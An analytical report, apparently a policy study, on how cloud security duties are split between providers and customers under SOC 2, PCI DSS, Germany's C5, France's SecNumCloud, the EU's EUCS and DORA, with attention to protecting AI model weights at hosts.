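US accounting firms that do this work undergo a peer review every three years, in which an outside accountant examines a selection of their files. The selection must include some SOC 1 or SOC 2 work if the firm does any. A file is "nonconforming" if the firm departed from professional standards in a way that matters to a reasonable user of the report.

The AICPA's *Annual Report on Oversight* (2025) gives these results for SOC reports:

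| Year | Files reviewed | Nonconforming | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 214 | 15 | 7% |
| 2023 | 236 | 37 | 16% |
| 2024 | 216 | 41 | 19% |

The share across all types of work was 12% or 13% each year, so SOC reports went from better than average to worse than average. An auditor can do poor work on a well-run company, so the figures don't show that 19% of providers had bad security. Reviewers may also have become stricter as worries about SOC 2 grew.

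Reviewers also miss problems. The AICPA has experts re-examine some of the files in high-risk categories, which include SOC work. In 2024 the experts found that 20 of 75 files were nonconforming, and the original reviewers had caught 12 of those 20. Most of these rechecks concern employee benefit plans and government grants, so the 60% detection rate may not apply to SOC reports.

Part of the problem comes from software that collects audit evidence and drafts much of the paperwork. The AICPA warned reviewers in December 2022 that auditors might rely too much on these tools without testing them, according to *Completing Peer Review Engagement Profiles* by the accounting firm Maner Costerisan. The tools can reduce auditors' paperwork, but they also make it easy to issue the same report to every client.

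In March 2026 an anonymous writer alleged in *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026) that Delve, a startup that sold such software, invented evidence and wrote auditors' conclusions for firms that approved them without proper checks. WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker* reports that 493 of the 494 leaked reports were nearly identical, with the same typing error repeated. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reports that Delve disputed the allegations and attributed the similarities to standard templates. Several clients moved to its competitors.

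A shared template could well explain a repeated typing error, but not invented evidence. The accounting commentator Oliver had not verified the allegations but found them specific enough to take seriously (*SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam*). If the reports were copied, their lists of customer controls may have been copied too, with duties that didn't fit the service. According to IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), liability may fall on the companies that relied on flawed reports.

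The AICPA responded to the wider problem in May 2026. Reviewers should expect to treat a firm's SOC 2 files as nonconforming if they have identical reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and tests, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026). Because one file can't reveal copying, the AICPA suggests that reviewers who see warning signs, such as an implausibly quick audit, compare several files, often about five. This should catch crude copying, but a firm that varied the wording would be harder to catch.

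The 2024 SOC Benchmark Study, summarised in Mondaq's *The Evolution of SOC Reporting*, found that 10.9% of opinions were qualified, up from 8% the year before. It also found reports in which auditors had recorded numerous exceptions (failed tests) without qualifying the opinion, so a customer that reads only the opinion would miss them.

The most common reason for a qualified opinion was failure in user access reviews, the periodic checks of who still has an account. These reviews should catch accounts that departed employees still have. The study covers providers, which know that an auditor will look at their records. Customers whose records nobody examines probably do no better, and GAO's audits of federal agencies support this.

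### A list of duties compared with a matrix

A responsibility matrix has a row for every control in a fixed catalogue, so an unassigned control shows up as an empty cell. In a SOC 2 report, the provider chooses its own controls and then lists what it needs from customers. A task that appears in neither place is assigned to no one. For example, the provider might say that it logs its own staff's activity on the system but not mention logging the activity of the customer's administrators. The omission would not be visible in the report, and a customer could reasonably assume that the provider keeps both sets of logs.

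A responsibility matrix contains no evidence that controls work, whereas a type 2 report lists the auditor's tests and their results. A customer can see from the report, for example, that a control failed in three of 25 cases. Customers can combine the two by marking each control in a catalogue as tested at the provider, assumed to be in place at the customer, assumed to be in place at a subcontractor, or missing. Germany's C5 reports make this easier because they use the same audit method with a fixed set of cloud criteria.

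The AICPA is revising its SOC 2 criteria. Umesh (2026) reports in *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* that an October 2026 draft would merge overlapping trust services criteria, drop some, and apply to engagements starting on or after 31 December 2027. O'Bannon (2026) reports in *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria* that in November the AICPA also asked for comments on new criteria for the provider's description. Providers disclose the assumed customer controls in that description, so the new criteria could do more to clarify who is responsible for which controls.

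The October draft adds points on AI, including prompt manipulation, data poisoning and the management of training data. Umesh does not list theft of model weights among them. The general access criteria would still apply to weights, as they do to any other confidential file.

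## PCI DSS: written responsibility for card data

In a SOC 2 report, a task that the provider never mentions is assigned to nobody. The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), which protects payment-card data, makes such a gap harder to overlook. It has a fixed list of controls, which it calls requirements, and the customer must keep a record of who carries out each one. The provider must supply the information for that record when the customer asks.

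### Who imposes the standard

American Express, Discover, JCB, Mastercard and Visa formed the PCI Security Standards Council in 2006 to manage card security standards, according to *PCI DSS v4.0.1 Sets New Baseline For Cardholder Data Security*, a guide by the compliance vendor Bright Defense. The Council writes the requirements but does not enforce them. Under its *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), card companies and banks decide who must comply and who must prove compliance.

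The obligation reaches an online shop through a chain of contracts. Visa's rules bind the financial institutions in its network. The shop's bank, called the acquirer, requires compliance in its contract with the shop, and the shop must get written commitments from its own providers. Rescana's *PCI DSS Third-Party Risk*, another vendor's guide, notes that no regulator enforces the standard.

The standard covers companies that store, process or transmit card data, and those that could affect the security of that data. A cloud provider can therefore fall under it without seeing a card number.

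Version 4.0 came out in March 2022 with 64 new requirements. Thirteen took effect immediately and the other 51 became mandatory on 31 March 2025 (Bloomfield, 2025, *Latest Insights from the PCI Security Standards Council*). The current version, 4.0.1, dates from June 2024 and corrected errors without adding requirements. The Council collected comments on it from 3 June to 20 July 2026 as the first step towards the next version (PCI Security Standards Council, *Request for Comments*).

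### The requirements behind the matrix

The responsibility matrix comes from five requirements. The last column draws on the PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI DSS v3.2.1 to v4.0 Summary of Changes* (2022).

| Requirement | Who must act | What they must do | Change in version 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.8.2 | Customer | Keep a written agreement in which each provider accepts responsibility for the card data it holds or could affect | Wording only |
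| 12.8.4 | Customer | Check each provider's compliance at least once every 12 months | Clarified that some of a provider's failures count against the customer |
| 12.8.5 | Customer | Record which requirements the provider manages, which the customer manages and which they share | Clarified that the record includes shared requirements |
| 12.9.1 | Provider | Give customers the written acceptance | Carried over |
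| 12.9.2 | Provider | Tell customers, on request, its compliance status and who is responsible for what | New, effective immediately |

The written acceptance under 12.8.2 has to be in the agreement itself. A responsibility matrix, a compliance certificate or a statement on the provider's website does not count. The customer needs both a contract containing the acceptance and a separate record of who is responsible for what, which the standard doesn't require the contract to include.

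Under 12.8.4, a customer only has to check its provider's PCI DSS status yearly, so it can satisfy the rule even if the provider fails the standard. But if the provider carries out a requirement on the customer's behalf and fails it, the customer fails it too. For example, if a provider runs a shop's firewall and can't show that the firewall meets the standard, the shop has no compliant firewall. This gives the customer a reason to read the provider's evidence, whereas a clean SOC 2 report may not.

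The provider can supply that evidence by having its own yearly assessment and sharing the results, or by letting each customer's assessor examine it. A place on a card company's list of compliant providers may be enough for monitoring, but it doesn't prove that the provider meets a particular requirement for a particular customer.

Before version 4, customers had to keep the record, but no requirement obliged providers to help them fill it in. A law firm's 2014 article on JD Supra described providers that refused to compensate merchants for breaches and refused audits once a merchant had chosen them. That August, the PCI Security Standards Council published guidance with a sample matrix, *Third-Party Security Assurance* (2014). The working group of merchants, banks and providers behind it had already influenced requirements 12.8 and 12.9 in version 3.0, according to ATM Marketplace. The sample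 was only advice, and a small shop had little leverage over a large provider. Small shops can now cite requirement 12.9.2, but it does not entitle them to compensation or to audit the provider themselves.

### One shop and two providers

Suppose a shop runs its website on rented virtual machines and takes payments through a form supplied by a payment processor. The form sits in an iframe, a window in the shop's page that displays a page from the processor's server. Card numbers go straight to the processor. An invented matrix for the shop might include these rows:

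| Task | Cloud provider | Shop | Payment processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard the machines (9) | The machines it rents to the shop | None | The machines behind the form |
| Install critical updates within a month (6.3.3) | Host system | Guest system and shop software | Payment systems |
| Test the separation between customers every six months (A1.1.4) | Its cloud customers | None | Its merchants |
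| Scan for weaknesses every quarter (11.3) | Network addresses it lists as its own | The shop's other addresses | Its own addresses |
| Protect stored card numbers (3) | None | None, as it stores none | All |
| Manage scripts (6.4.3) | None | On the page around the form | Inside the form |
| Check for tampering at least weekly (11.6.1) | None | The page around the form | The form |
| Record who does what (12.8.5) | Answers the shop's requests | Keeps the record | Answers the shop's requests |

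Unlike SP 800-53, PCI DSS sets one deadline for critical updates for all three companies. Each company sets its own deadline for less serious updates. The scanning row comes from the Council's example of something a cloud provider should spell out, because an address on neither party's list goes unscanned.

AWS's *PCI DSS Security Maturity Model* tells customers to list AWS as a provider, monitor its compliance and keep a shared responsibility matrix. A shop could easily forget to do this because its cloud provider has no obvious connection with payments.

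### How the script duty moves

Scripts are programs that run in the shopper's browser. A shop may load them for advertising, chat or visitor statistics, often from other companies' servers. An attacker who alters one can copy the card details a shopper types into the page. The iframe should keep the shop's scripts away from the processor's form, but an altered script can lay a fake form over the real one. The shopper fills in the fake form, sees an error and enters the details again in the real one.

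SecurityMetrics' *PCI DSS v4 Guidance Document* describes thefts of card data from shop pages that embedded a payment provider's form, even though the payments went through normally. The shop had no card data on its servers and the provider did not control the shop's page, so neither had an obvious reason to watch the scripts on that page.

Requirements 6.4.3 and 11.6.1 were the Council's answer. Under 6.4.3, a company must authorise each script on a payment page, ensure nobody has tampered with it, and keep an inventory that explains why each script is necessary. Under 11.6.1, it must check the page as the shopper's browser receives it, at least weekly or at an interval that it justifies with a risk analysis. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Page Security and Preventing E-Skimming* (2025) shows how the owner changes with the design of the checkout:

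| How the shop takes the card details | Shop's scripts | Processor's scripts |
|---|---|---|
| Form on the shop's own page | All those on its pages | Any it supplies |
| Processor's form embedded in the shop's page | Those on the surrounding page | Those inside the form |
| Shop's page redirects to the processor's site | Unclear | Any it supplies |
| Shop sends a link to the processor's site | None | Any it supplies |

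The third row is unclear because the guidance contradicts itself. Its table makes the shop responsible for scripts on a page that redirects, but two pages later the Council exempts such pages from both requirements. A shop could cite the document whether it does the work or skips it. The exemption is hard to justify fully, since an altered script could send shoppers to a fake payment site.

A script supplier doesn't count as a provider under 12.8 and 12.9 if it supplies only scripts that are unrelated to payment and can't affect card data. The shop then has no right under 12.9.2 to information from that supplier. The exemption is slightly circular, since the Council wrote the script requirements because an altered marketing script can steal card data.

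In early 2025 the duty moved again for merchants that use Self-Assessment Questionnaire A (SAQ A), the short form for those that have outsourced all handling of card data. It is one of ten such questionnaires, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *PCI SSC Clarifies Obligations for Ecommerce Merchants That Outsource Payment Card Processing* (2025). The October 2024 edition included both script requirements. *Important Updates Announced for Merchants Validating to Self-Assessment Questionnaire A* (Malone, 2025) explains that the Council removed them after complaints about their complexity. The new edition took effect on 31 March 2025, the day the requirements became mandatory, so merchants using SAQ A never had to report on them.

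In exchange, a shop must confirm that its site is not susceptible to script attacks before it can use SAQ A. The PCI Security Standards Council's *FAQ Clarifies New SAQ A Eligibility Criteria for E-Commerce Merchants* offers two ways to do this. The shop can protect its page with techniques like those in requirements 6.4.3 and 11.6.1, or it can get the processor's confirmation that the payment form, if installed as instructed, protects the shop's page too. The condition applies only to shops that embed the payment form in their own page.

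With that confirmation, the shop is no longer solely responsible for the script row in the matrix. The processor supplies the protection and the shop must install it correctly, which the Cloud Security Alliance would call "shared (dependent)". Malone stresses that the underlying requirements remain in PCI DSS, so the shop's bank could still ask about them.

The processor's confirmation is valuable because a shop that cannot meet the condition has to use a longer form, SAQ A-EP, which has more than 100 additional requirements according to *PCI Council Released Update of SAQ A*, by the assessment firm usd. Processors want to keep their merchants, so they have good reason to give the confirmation freely. Since the form is a self-assessment, an outsider may never check whether the shop followed the installation instructions.

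Larger merchants may also benefit. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Update to FAQ 1331* (2025) allows a merchant that needs a full assessment to use a short form as a guide to which requirements apply, if its assessor agrees. The assessor Briel (2026), in *Beyond the checkout button*, describes the same position on SAQ A in November 2026 and advises merchants to confirm their obligations with their bank or card company. Briel also wants shops to allocate the work internally, because marketing staff often add scripts that the security team is supposed to control.

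### Who pays when a duty is missed

Penalties pass down the same chain of contracts. Visa (2024) calls them "non-compliance assessments" in a rulebook that binds financial institutions. A merchant's bank is therefore the first to be charged for the merchant's failure, according to *How Visa and Mastercard Ensure Compliance for Acquirers and Issuers*, a guide by the payment company DECTA. The bank can then recover the money from the merchant if their contract allows it, which gives the bank a strong reason to include such a term. The merchant may in turn try to recover it from the provider. Visa leaves proprietary information and some security details out of the public rulebook, so a merchant may not be able to see every rule behind a charge.

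The merchant stays responsible for work it gives to a provider. Under PCI DSS, using a compliant provider does not make the customer compliant, and the customer must still ensure that the provider protects the data. *Service Provider PCI-DSS Responsibility Matrix* (2022), from the telecoms company Allstream, similarly leaves the customer with "ultimate responsibility" for its own compliance. If an attacker altered the processor's form in the example, the shop could face a bill from its bank for a task that the matrix gave to the processor. The shop would get the money back only if its contract with the processor provided for that, and the providers described in 2014 were refusing such terms.

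As a non-financial penalty, a bank or card company can order extra checks on a company that has had significant or repeated breaches. Visa has separate requirements for the period after a breach, which it updated in June 2026 (*What To Do If Compromised*, 2026).

For smaller merchants, a breach may be the first time anyone else examines the allocation of responsibility. Mastercard asks merchants with more than 20,000 and up to one million online transactions a year, and those in its lowest tier, for an annual self-assessment questionnaire.

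There is less evidence on how often unclear ownership leads to a breach. The Council reports a significant increase in the theft of card data from online checkouts, and Cloud Security Alliance's *How to Spot and Stop E-Skimming Before It Hijacks Your Customers* reports that many small businesses assume outsourcing checkout automatically reduces their obligations. Together, these reports make confusion a plausible cause of some thefts, but they don't show how many. The Council also calls it "inevitable" that without a shared understanding each party will assume a task belongs to the other. That is a prediction rather than a finding, and it is probably too strong, although the thefts from embedded forms fit it well.

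### Two records and no fixed format

PCI DSS has an advantage over FedRAMP, whose assessor does not test the agency's share of the controls. In a full PCI DSS assessment, the shop's assessor must examine the shop's record and interview its staff about it, and the provider's assessor must examine the provider's procedures for answering customers.

However, the PCI Security Standards Council does not prescribe the form of the record, and one of its FAQs describes a matrix as just "one tool" for the purpose. The shop in the example could get a spreadsheet from its cloud provider and two pages of prose from its processor, though it could at least match them by requirement number. The advice to explain how the parties divide a shared requirement is only in the guidance, so an entry of just "shared" could satisfy the wording of 12.8.5. The test for 12.9.2 covers whether the provider has a process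 for answering, not whether its answers are right or match the customer's record.

The duty on both sides matters more than a standard layout would, because a customer with a vague matrix can go back to the provider and ask again, while a template is useless if the provider won't fill it in. The Council could still have both, as it already has a sample matrix. Making a description compulsory for every shared row would add little work for providers, since they may give all their customers the same answer.

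An AI developer and its host could copy most of this. PCI DSS also has extra rules for providers whose customers share systems, and several would help protect model weights. The provider must not enter a customer's environment without authorisation, and it must switch on activity logs by default and support a prompt investigation after a suspected breach. Companies that rent out only space, equipment and bandwidth in a data centre are exempt from these rules, so a developer that rents on those terms would have to negotiate for the same protections.

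Under PCI DSS, a provider that stores only encrypted card data and cannot decrypt it may be able to leave that data out of its own assessment, although it must still control access to the storage. A host that stores encrypted weights could claim the same exclusion. It could no longer do so once it ran the model with the weights decrypted, so the matrix would need separate rows for storage and use.

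Enforcement would be harder to copy. Card companies can impose these duties because shops must agree to their terms to accept their cards. No private body has similar power over AI developers and hosts, so the duty to document would have to come from a law or from the contract between developer and host.

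## European cloud certification: C5, SecNumCloud and EUCS

National cybersecurity agencies write Europe's best-known cloud security schemes, and governments require some of them for sensitive work. Germany's scheme, the Cloud Computing Compliance Criteria Catalogue (C5), combines the audit method behind SOC 2 reports with a fixed list of criteria. France's scheme, SecNumCloud, also limits who may own a provider, to make it harder for foreign governments to obtain customers' data. Since 2019 the EU has been trying to agree on a single scheme, the European Cybersecurity Certification Scheme for Cloud Services (EUCS). The main obstacle has been disagreement over whether to include rules like France's.

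### How a C5 audit works

Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) first published C5 in 2016. The second edition, *Kriterienkatalog Cloud Computing* (2020), covers 17 areas, from physical security to the handling of government requests for data. Its criteria set goals, and each provider chooses the controls to meet them.

C5's basic criteria are the minimum for data with ordinary protection needs, and every C5 audit covers them. The additional criteria are for more sensitive data, and a provider can leave them out. An AI developer looking for a host for its weights would therefore have to check whether a provider's report covers the additional criteria.

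As with SOC 2, the provider pays an independent accountant for a type 1 or type 2 report, but BSI accepts type 1 only for a service's first audit. If the accountant finds a failed control, the provider must state whether it had noticed the failure itself and when it expects to fix it. The accountant does not check these statements.

BSI does not select the auditors or check their reports. BSI's *C5 introduction* leaves customers to obtain the report every year and draw their own conclusions. BSI also advises customers to make compliance a term of the contract, which would make failing a criterion a breach of contract.

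BSI does not penalize a provider for a bad C5 report, but other rules can keep a provider out of a market if it has no report. According to the accounting firm Rödl (2025), cloud services used in German healthcare have needed a type 2 C5 report since 1 July 2025.

### A criterion and its customer counterpart

The 2020 edition of C5 introduced "corresponding criteria", which mark where customers probably have their own duties. BSI's example is patching the operating system, which is typically the customer's responsibility under IaaS and the provider's under SaaS.

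A criterion on fixing known flaws could work as follows for a customer that rents virtual machines. The split of responsibility comes from BSI's example, and the other details are invented.

| Part of the process | Contents |
|---|---|
| C5 criterion | The provider deals with known flaws in the systems it is responsible for |
| Provider's control | Patch the host systems within 30 days of an update's release |
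| Corresponding criterion | The customer patches its guest systems |
| Provider's description | States that customers must patch their own guest systems |
| Auditor's work | Tests a sample of host patches and judges whether the description explains the customer's part properly |
| Customer's work | Sets up its own patching, which the provider's auditor does not test |

C5 improves on SOC 2 in how customer duties are identified. In a SOC 2 report, the provider alone decides which customer controls to list, whereas a C5 auditor can compare the provider's list with BSI's and ask about a missing duty. But BSI lists corresponding customer duties for only some of the criteria, and warns that they are neither complete nor valid for every cloud service. A customer still has to look for duties that neither BSI nor the provider listed.

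C5 is also slightly stricter about subcontractors than other audit schemes. A provider may carve a subcontractor out of its report, but must then describe the controls it uses to monitor that subcontractor. BSI presumes that anyone who runs a data centre for the provider is a subcontractor for physical security.

### The 2026 edition

BSI published C5:2026 on 7 April 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Federal Office for Information Security published Cloud Computing Compliance Criteria Catalogue (C5):2026* (2026) reports that the new edition applies to all C5 audits that start on or after 1 June 2027. Providers can adopt it earlier, so customers may see reports under both editions for a while.

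The number of criteria rises from 121 to 168, according to the accounting firm KPMG, and BSI has divided them into sub-criteria. This should make the allocation of responsibility more detailed, since auditors will have to report more fully on how the provider meets each requirement and what its subcontractors do. The criteria for key management increase from two to 14. New criteria also cover two subjects that bear directly on model weights, the separation of customers from one another and confidential computing, in which special hardware shields data from the host's software while a program is using it.

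The new edition appears to still cover the customer's duties, since the consultancy adesso describes the 2025 draft as having "Complementary Customer Criteria". BSI also plans a machine-readable version, which would make it easier to compare a provider's answers with the customer's.

The 2020 edition already required a provider to disclose its legal jurisdiction and the places where it and its subcontractors handle customers' data. Under C5:2026, the provider must also disclose the legal position of any parent company, according to heise online's *BSI criteria catalog for cloud computing C5 requires more*. A German subsidiary of an American company could meet this requirement by naming the American laws that apply to its parent, and BSI leaves the customer to decide whether those laws matter.

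### What SecNumCloud demands

France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, decides the question for the customer. Its scheme dates from the mid-2010s, but the current version, 3.2, added protection from non-European law in March 2022. ANSSI's *Prestataires de services d’informatique en nuage (SecNumCloud)* (2022) sets these conditions for a qualified provider:

- Its registered office, central administration and main establishment must be in the EU.
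- No single company based outside the EU may hold more than 24 percent of its capital or votes, and all such companies together may not hold more than 39 percent.
- Those shareholders may not have a veto or the right to appoint most of its board.
- It must store and process customers' data in the EU, and administer the service from there.
- A non-European supplier, or a supplier under non-European control, must have no technical means of obtaining that data.
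- The provider must be able to keep the service running with its own skills or with help from at least two other companies, unless the supplier it relies on is itself qualified.

Support staff may work from outside the EU if someone inside the EU controls and supervises their access. The last condition is a precaution against a supplier withdrawing, perhaps because its government orders it to.

These rules add to a conventional security standard. In *S3NS & Sovereignty*, the analyst Patience (2026) counts 276 requirements in 15 areas, most of which are unrelated to ownership. ANSSI will not issue the certificate until the provider has fixed any critical flaws found in the initial review.

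SecNumCloud requires the provider to sign a service agreement rather than complete a responsibility matrix. The agreement sets out the duties of each party, including any other companies involved in the service, and lists what the provider is not responsible for. ANSSI does not require it to assign duties control by control, so it can be fairly vague. The requirements for backups are more exact. If the provider does not back up customers' data automatically, it must warn them of the risk and specify the steps they have to take.

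SecNumCloud also gives customers better remedies than C5 does. They can complain to ANSSI, the provider can't change the service agreement without their consent, and they can leave without penalty if the provider loses its qualification. The provider has one month to tell them about any change that could affect its protection from foreign law.

A qualified provider may also sell unqualified services, so ANSSI tells customers to have the agreement state that the particular service is qualified. An ANSSI leaflet says that the French state's cloud policy requires SecNumCloud services for sensitive government data.

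### American technology under French management

The ownership limits would exclude any provider that Amazon, Google or Microsoft wholly owns. The French government told the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, that AWS's "European Sovereign Cloud" would have to meet all the SecNumCloud criteria, including those on foreign law, to qualify. American companies have instead supplied their technology to French-controlled providers.

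The first of these to qualify was S3NS, a venture between Google and the French defence company Thales, which is the majority shareholder. ANSSI approved it on 17 December 2025 for more than twenty services, according to Thales' *S3NS receives SecNumCloud qualification*. The provider directory Cloud Landscape's *S3NS (Thales Trusted Cloud)* describes how the companies divide the work. Together with ANSSI's rules, it gives roughly this allocation:

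| Task | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Write the cloud software and its updates | Google |
| Check each update before it goes live | S3NS, in a test stage under Thales's control |
| Run the machines | S3NS's French staff, on infrastructure separate from Google's |
| Guard customers' data and technical records | S3NS; Google must have no technical means of reaching them |
| Keep the service running if Google withdraws | S3NS |
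| Manage the accounts of its own staff | The customer |

The task in the second row is probably the hardest to do well. S3NS has to check a large amount of software that it didn't write, much as the Defense Department's escorts had to judge the work of Microsoft's engineers. A test stage gives S3NS time to inspect an update and the power to refuse it. But refusing a security patch is also risky, and a carefully hidden flaw could still get through.

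The fifth row is also hard to test in advance. S3NS could presumably run its existing software for some time without Google, but it would have to find and fix new flaws itself.

Bleu, which offers Microsoft's Azure and 365 services, has no American shareholder. Orange Business describes it as an equal venture between Orange and the consultancy Capgemini. The ownership limits therefore matter less to Bleu than the rules on suppliers' access and on operating without those suppliers. Bleu was still awaiting qualification when ActuIA's *Orange Business obtains SecNumCloud security visa for its Cloud Avenue SecNum offering* reported that approval was due in the first half of 2026. Buyers can confirm its status in ANSSI's public catalogue of qualified providers.

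### The dispute over an EU scheme

The EU's Cybersecurity Act gave ENISA, the bloc's cybersecurity agency, the job of drafting EU-wide certification schemes. ENISA published its first draft of the cloud scheme in December 2020 and held a public consultation in 2021. That draft had no sovereignty requirements, which are rules to keep a provider independent of governments outside the EU.

Later drafts of EUCS added sovereignty requirements. One draft would have required providers at the "high" security level to keep data in the EU and have their headquarters there. The draft that member states reviewed in May 2023 confined the strictest rules to a new top level, "high+". IAPP's *New draft EU Cybersecurity Certification Scheme for Cloud Services under review* reports that only companies based in the EU and free of outside control could operate services at that level.

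France, which already had such rules, was the most prominent government in favour. Several other member states objected, as did American technology companies and many of their European customers. In November 2023, the European Banking Federation's *Joint Statement on EUCS* argued that the European cloud market was unlikely to meet demand in either quantity or quality, which would leave financial services vulnerable. The statement called for a purely technical scheme and complained that the new drafts had not been officially published, so the public had never had a chance to comment on the most disputed part.

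The scheme was voluntary, but the law firm Skadden (2023) pointed out that another EU law, the NIS 2 Directive, lets member states require important organisations to use certified products. A government could therefore have made the optional "high+" label a condition of doing business.

ENISA's draft of 22 March 2024 removed the sovereignty requirements. R Street's *European Cybersecurity Certification Scheme for Cloud Services (EUCS)* (2024) reports that the draft replaced them with an attestation from providers at the "high" level. Reuters' *EU drops sovereignty requirements in cybersecurity certification scheme, document shows* (2024) notes that Amazon, Google and Microsoft might find it easier to bid for European contracts.

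On the other side, a group of European cloud providers and users then protested in a statement carried by Global Security Mag's *EUCS* (2024). They wanted the top level to protect the most sensitive data from unlawful access. The small-business association DIGITAL SME added in *Changes to the EU Cloud Services Cybersecurity Certification Scheme* that the rules would help European providers grow, which is as much an industrial aim as a security one. Both sides had money at stake, since American companies stood to lose customers to European ones under the rules.

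The removal did not end the deadlock. In April 2025, *EU Cloud Certification at an Impasse* (Eckhardt and Hoffmann, 2025) reported that the sovereignty question was still delaying agreement. Without waiting for that agreement, Germany's BSI has since aligned C5:2026 with the draft EUCS requirements for the "substantial" level, one below "high", so providers may end up following much of the European text through a national scheme.

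### The 2026 proposals

In January 2026 the European Commission proposed a revised Cybersecurity Act, which would deal with risky foreign suppliers under separate supply-chain rules. On 3 June it proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act, which addresses sovereignty directly and would create four levels of assurance for use when public bodies buy cloud services. If both pass in roughly this form, the EUCS could become the technical scheme its critics wanted, and the argument over ownership could move to public purchasing.

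People disagree about how much the new levels would change. Tech Times' *EU Tech Sovereignty Laws Target Amazon, Microsoft, Google Cloud* (2026) reports that a US law on access to data prevents American companies from legally satisfying them. Irion (2026), in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, a report written with Zuzanna Warso, expects the act to preserve the status quo, partly because its legal threshold, a contribution to "the preservation of public order", would exclude some public-sector activities from the stricter treatment. Both could be right if the levels are strict but few purchases have to meet them.

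The proposal is still going through the EU's legislative process. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), dated 18 November, reports that several EU groups support the proposal, while critics, mostly from outside the EU, call it discriminatory. Connect Europe (2026), which represents telecoms companies, welcomes common sovereignty criteria if they are proportionate, but worries about indirect effects on private companies. That concern is reasonable after the argument over NIS 2.

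Germany has also separated security from independence, so a buyer can ask about each. In April, BSI published a second set of criteria, C3A, for judging how independent a cloud service is. C3A is non-binding and uses C5 as its security baseline.

### When a government compels the host

The European dispute concerns a risk that ordinary responsibility matrices miss, which is that a court in the host's home country may order it to copy a customer's files. Suppose a matrix makes the host responsible for limiting its administrators' access, and the host does this well. If an authorised administrator then copies the files under a court order and the system logs it correctly, the customer loses control of its data even though every control worked and both parties met their responsibilities.

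The best-known law of this kind is the US CLOUD Act of 2018. It lets American authorities demand data from providers under US jurisdiction even if the data is stored in another country, for example in a European data centre. The provider can contest a demand in court. ANSSI counts such laws among the threats to cloud hosts, alongside ordinary attackers.

A responsibility matrix could cover part of the risk that a government orders the host to hand over data. C5's section on government requests requires the provider to get a legal review of each request, inform customers and limit what it hands over, and a matrix can assign those tasks. But it cannot make the host responsible for refusing a lawful order. The customer has to deal with that possibility when it chooses a host, or by making the data unreadable to the host.

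Opponents reply that ownership rules raise costs without adding technical protection. The higher costs are plausible, since S3NS has to run a separate copy of Google's cloud with its own staff. Opponents are also right that the rules don't prevent break-ins, because French ownership doesn't get servers patched, and a badly run European host is easier to break into than a well-run American one.

It is weaker against legal orders, because the attacker does not need to defeat any security controls. Encryption under the customer's own keys should protect stored data from such an order, probably at a lower cost than setting up a new company, but it would not protect the weights of a running model. Until customers can rely on confidential computing to protect those weights, the host's nationality matters. SecNumCloud's treatment of suppliers is easier to defend on technical grounds, because it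 depends on whether they can reach the data as well as on who owns them.

Ownership rules also replace one government's power over the host with another's, since French courts can still compel S3NS. An American AI developer and its American host are already under the same government, so a European owner would add a second government that could demand the weights. Who can compel the host matters more when the developer rents machines abroad, where the host may answer to a government that wants a copy of the weights.

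S3NS may soon face a version of this problem. Patience reports that its plans include the foundations of Vertex AI, Google's platform for building and running AI models. If Google put its own model weights on that platform, the isolation that protects customers from Google would also prevent Google from guarding its weights directly. Google would have to rely on S3NS and French law to protect them.

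## DORA's contract terms for banks and insurers

C5 and SecNumCloud set requirements for the cloud provider, whereas the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since 17 January 2025, mainly sets them for the customer. EUR-Lex's *Digital operational resilience for the financial sector*, an official summary, explains that banks, insurers, investment firms and other regulated firms must be able to withstand and recover from computer failures and attacks. DORA prescribes much of the content of these firms' contracts for information and communication technology (ICT) services, including cloud services. It also lets EU authorities examine the most important providers directly.

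Under Article 28, a financial firm stays fully responsible for its legal duties when it outsources the work. If a bank's payments stop because its cloud provider made a mistake, the bank must still answer to its supervisor, and can then pursue the provider under their contract. PCI DSS treats merchants in much the same way, but card companies and banks enforce it, while DORA is enforced by a public authority, usually a national one, or the European Central Bank (ECB) for the largest banks.

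### What the contract must contain

Article 30 of DORA requires the firm and the provider to allocate their rights and obligations clearly in writing. The whole contract, including the service levels, must be in one document that both can keep on paper or download. A link to a web page that the provider can change at any time is probably not enough.

DORA requires some terms in every ICT contract and others only if the service supports a "critical or important function". Springlex's *Key contractual provisions*, an annotated copy of the article, defines this as a function whose failure would materially harm the firm's finances, the continuity of its services or its compliance with financial law. This would normally include a bank's payment system but not its staff canteen's booking system.

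| Subject | Every ICT contract | Added for critical or important functions |
|---|---|---|
| Service | A full description, including whether the provider may subcontract critical work | Precise performance targets, and prompt correction when the provider misses them |
| Location | Where the provider works and keeps data, with advance notice of any move | Nothing more |
| Data | Protection of the data, and its return if the contract ends or the provider becomes insolvent | Nothing more |
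| Security | Terms for the provider to join the firm's security training | An "appropriate level of security" and tested contingency plans |
| Incidents | Help from the provider, free or at a price fixed beforehand | Notice of any development that might seriously affect the service |
| Attack tests | Nothing | Full cooperation in the firm's threat-led penetration tests |
| Inspection | Cooperation with the firm's authorities | Unrestricted access, inspection and audit by the firm, its appointee and its supervisor |
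| Leaving | Termination rights and notice periods | A transition period during which the provider keeps the service running |

The rule on the price of incident help is useful because it requires the parties to agree on that price before an outage, while the bank still has bargaining power.

In a threat-led penetration test, hired attackers use the methods of criminals or spies against the firm's live systems. When those systems run on a provider's machines, the test is of little use without the provider's cooperation. Eurofi's *Cyber and digital operational resilience* (2026), a summary of a March seminar, attributes technical, organisational and strategic improvements across the financial sector to such tests.

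The firm's contracts must also let it terminate after a significant breach, when there is evidence of weaknesses in how the provider protects data, or when the arrangement prevents its supervisor from overseeing it effectively. For critical functions, the firm must have and test an exit plan for moving the service to another provider or back in-house.

### An audit clause and what it leaves open

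Providers generally put DORA's terms in an addendum to their standard contract. An audit clause might read as follows (the wording is invented):

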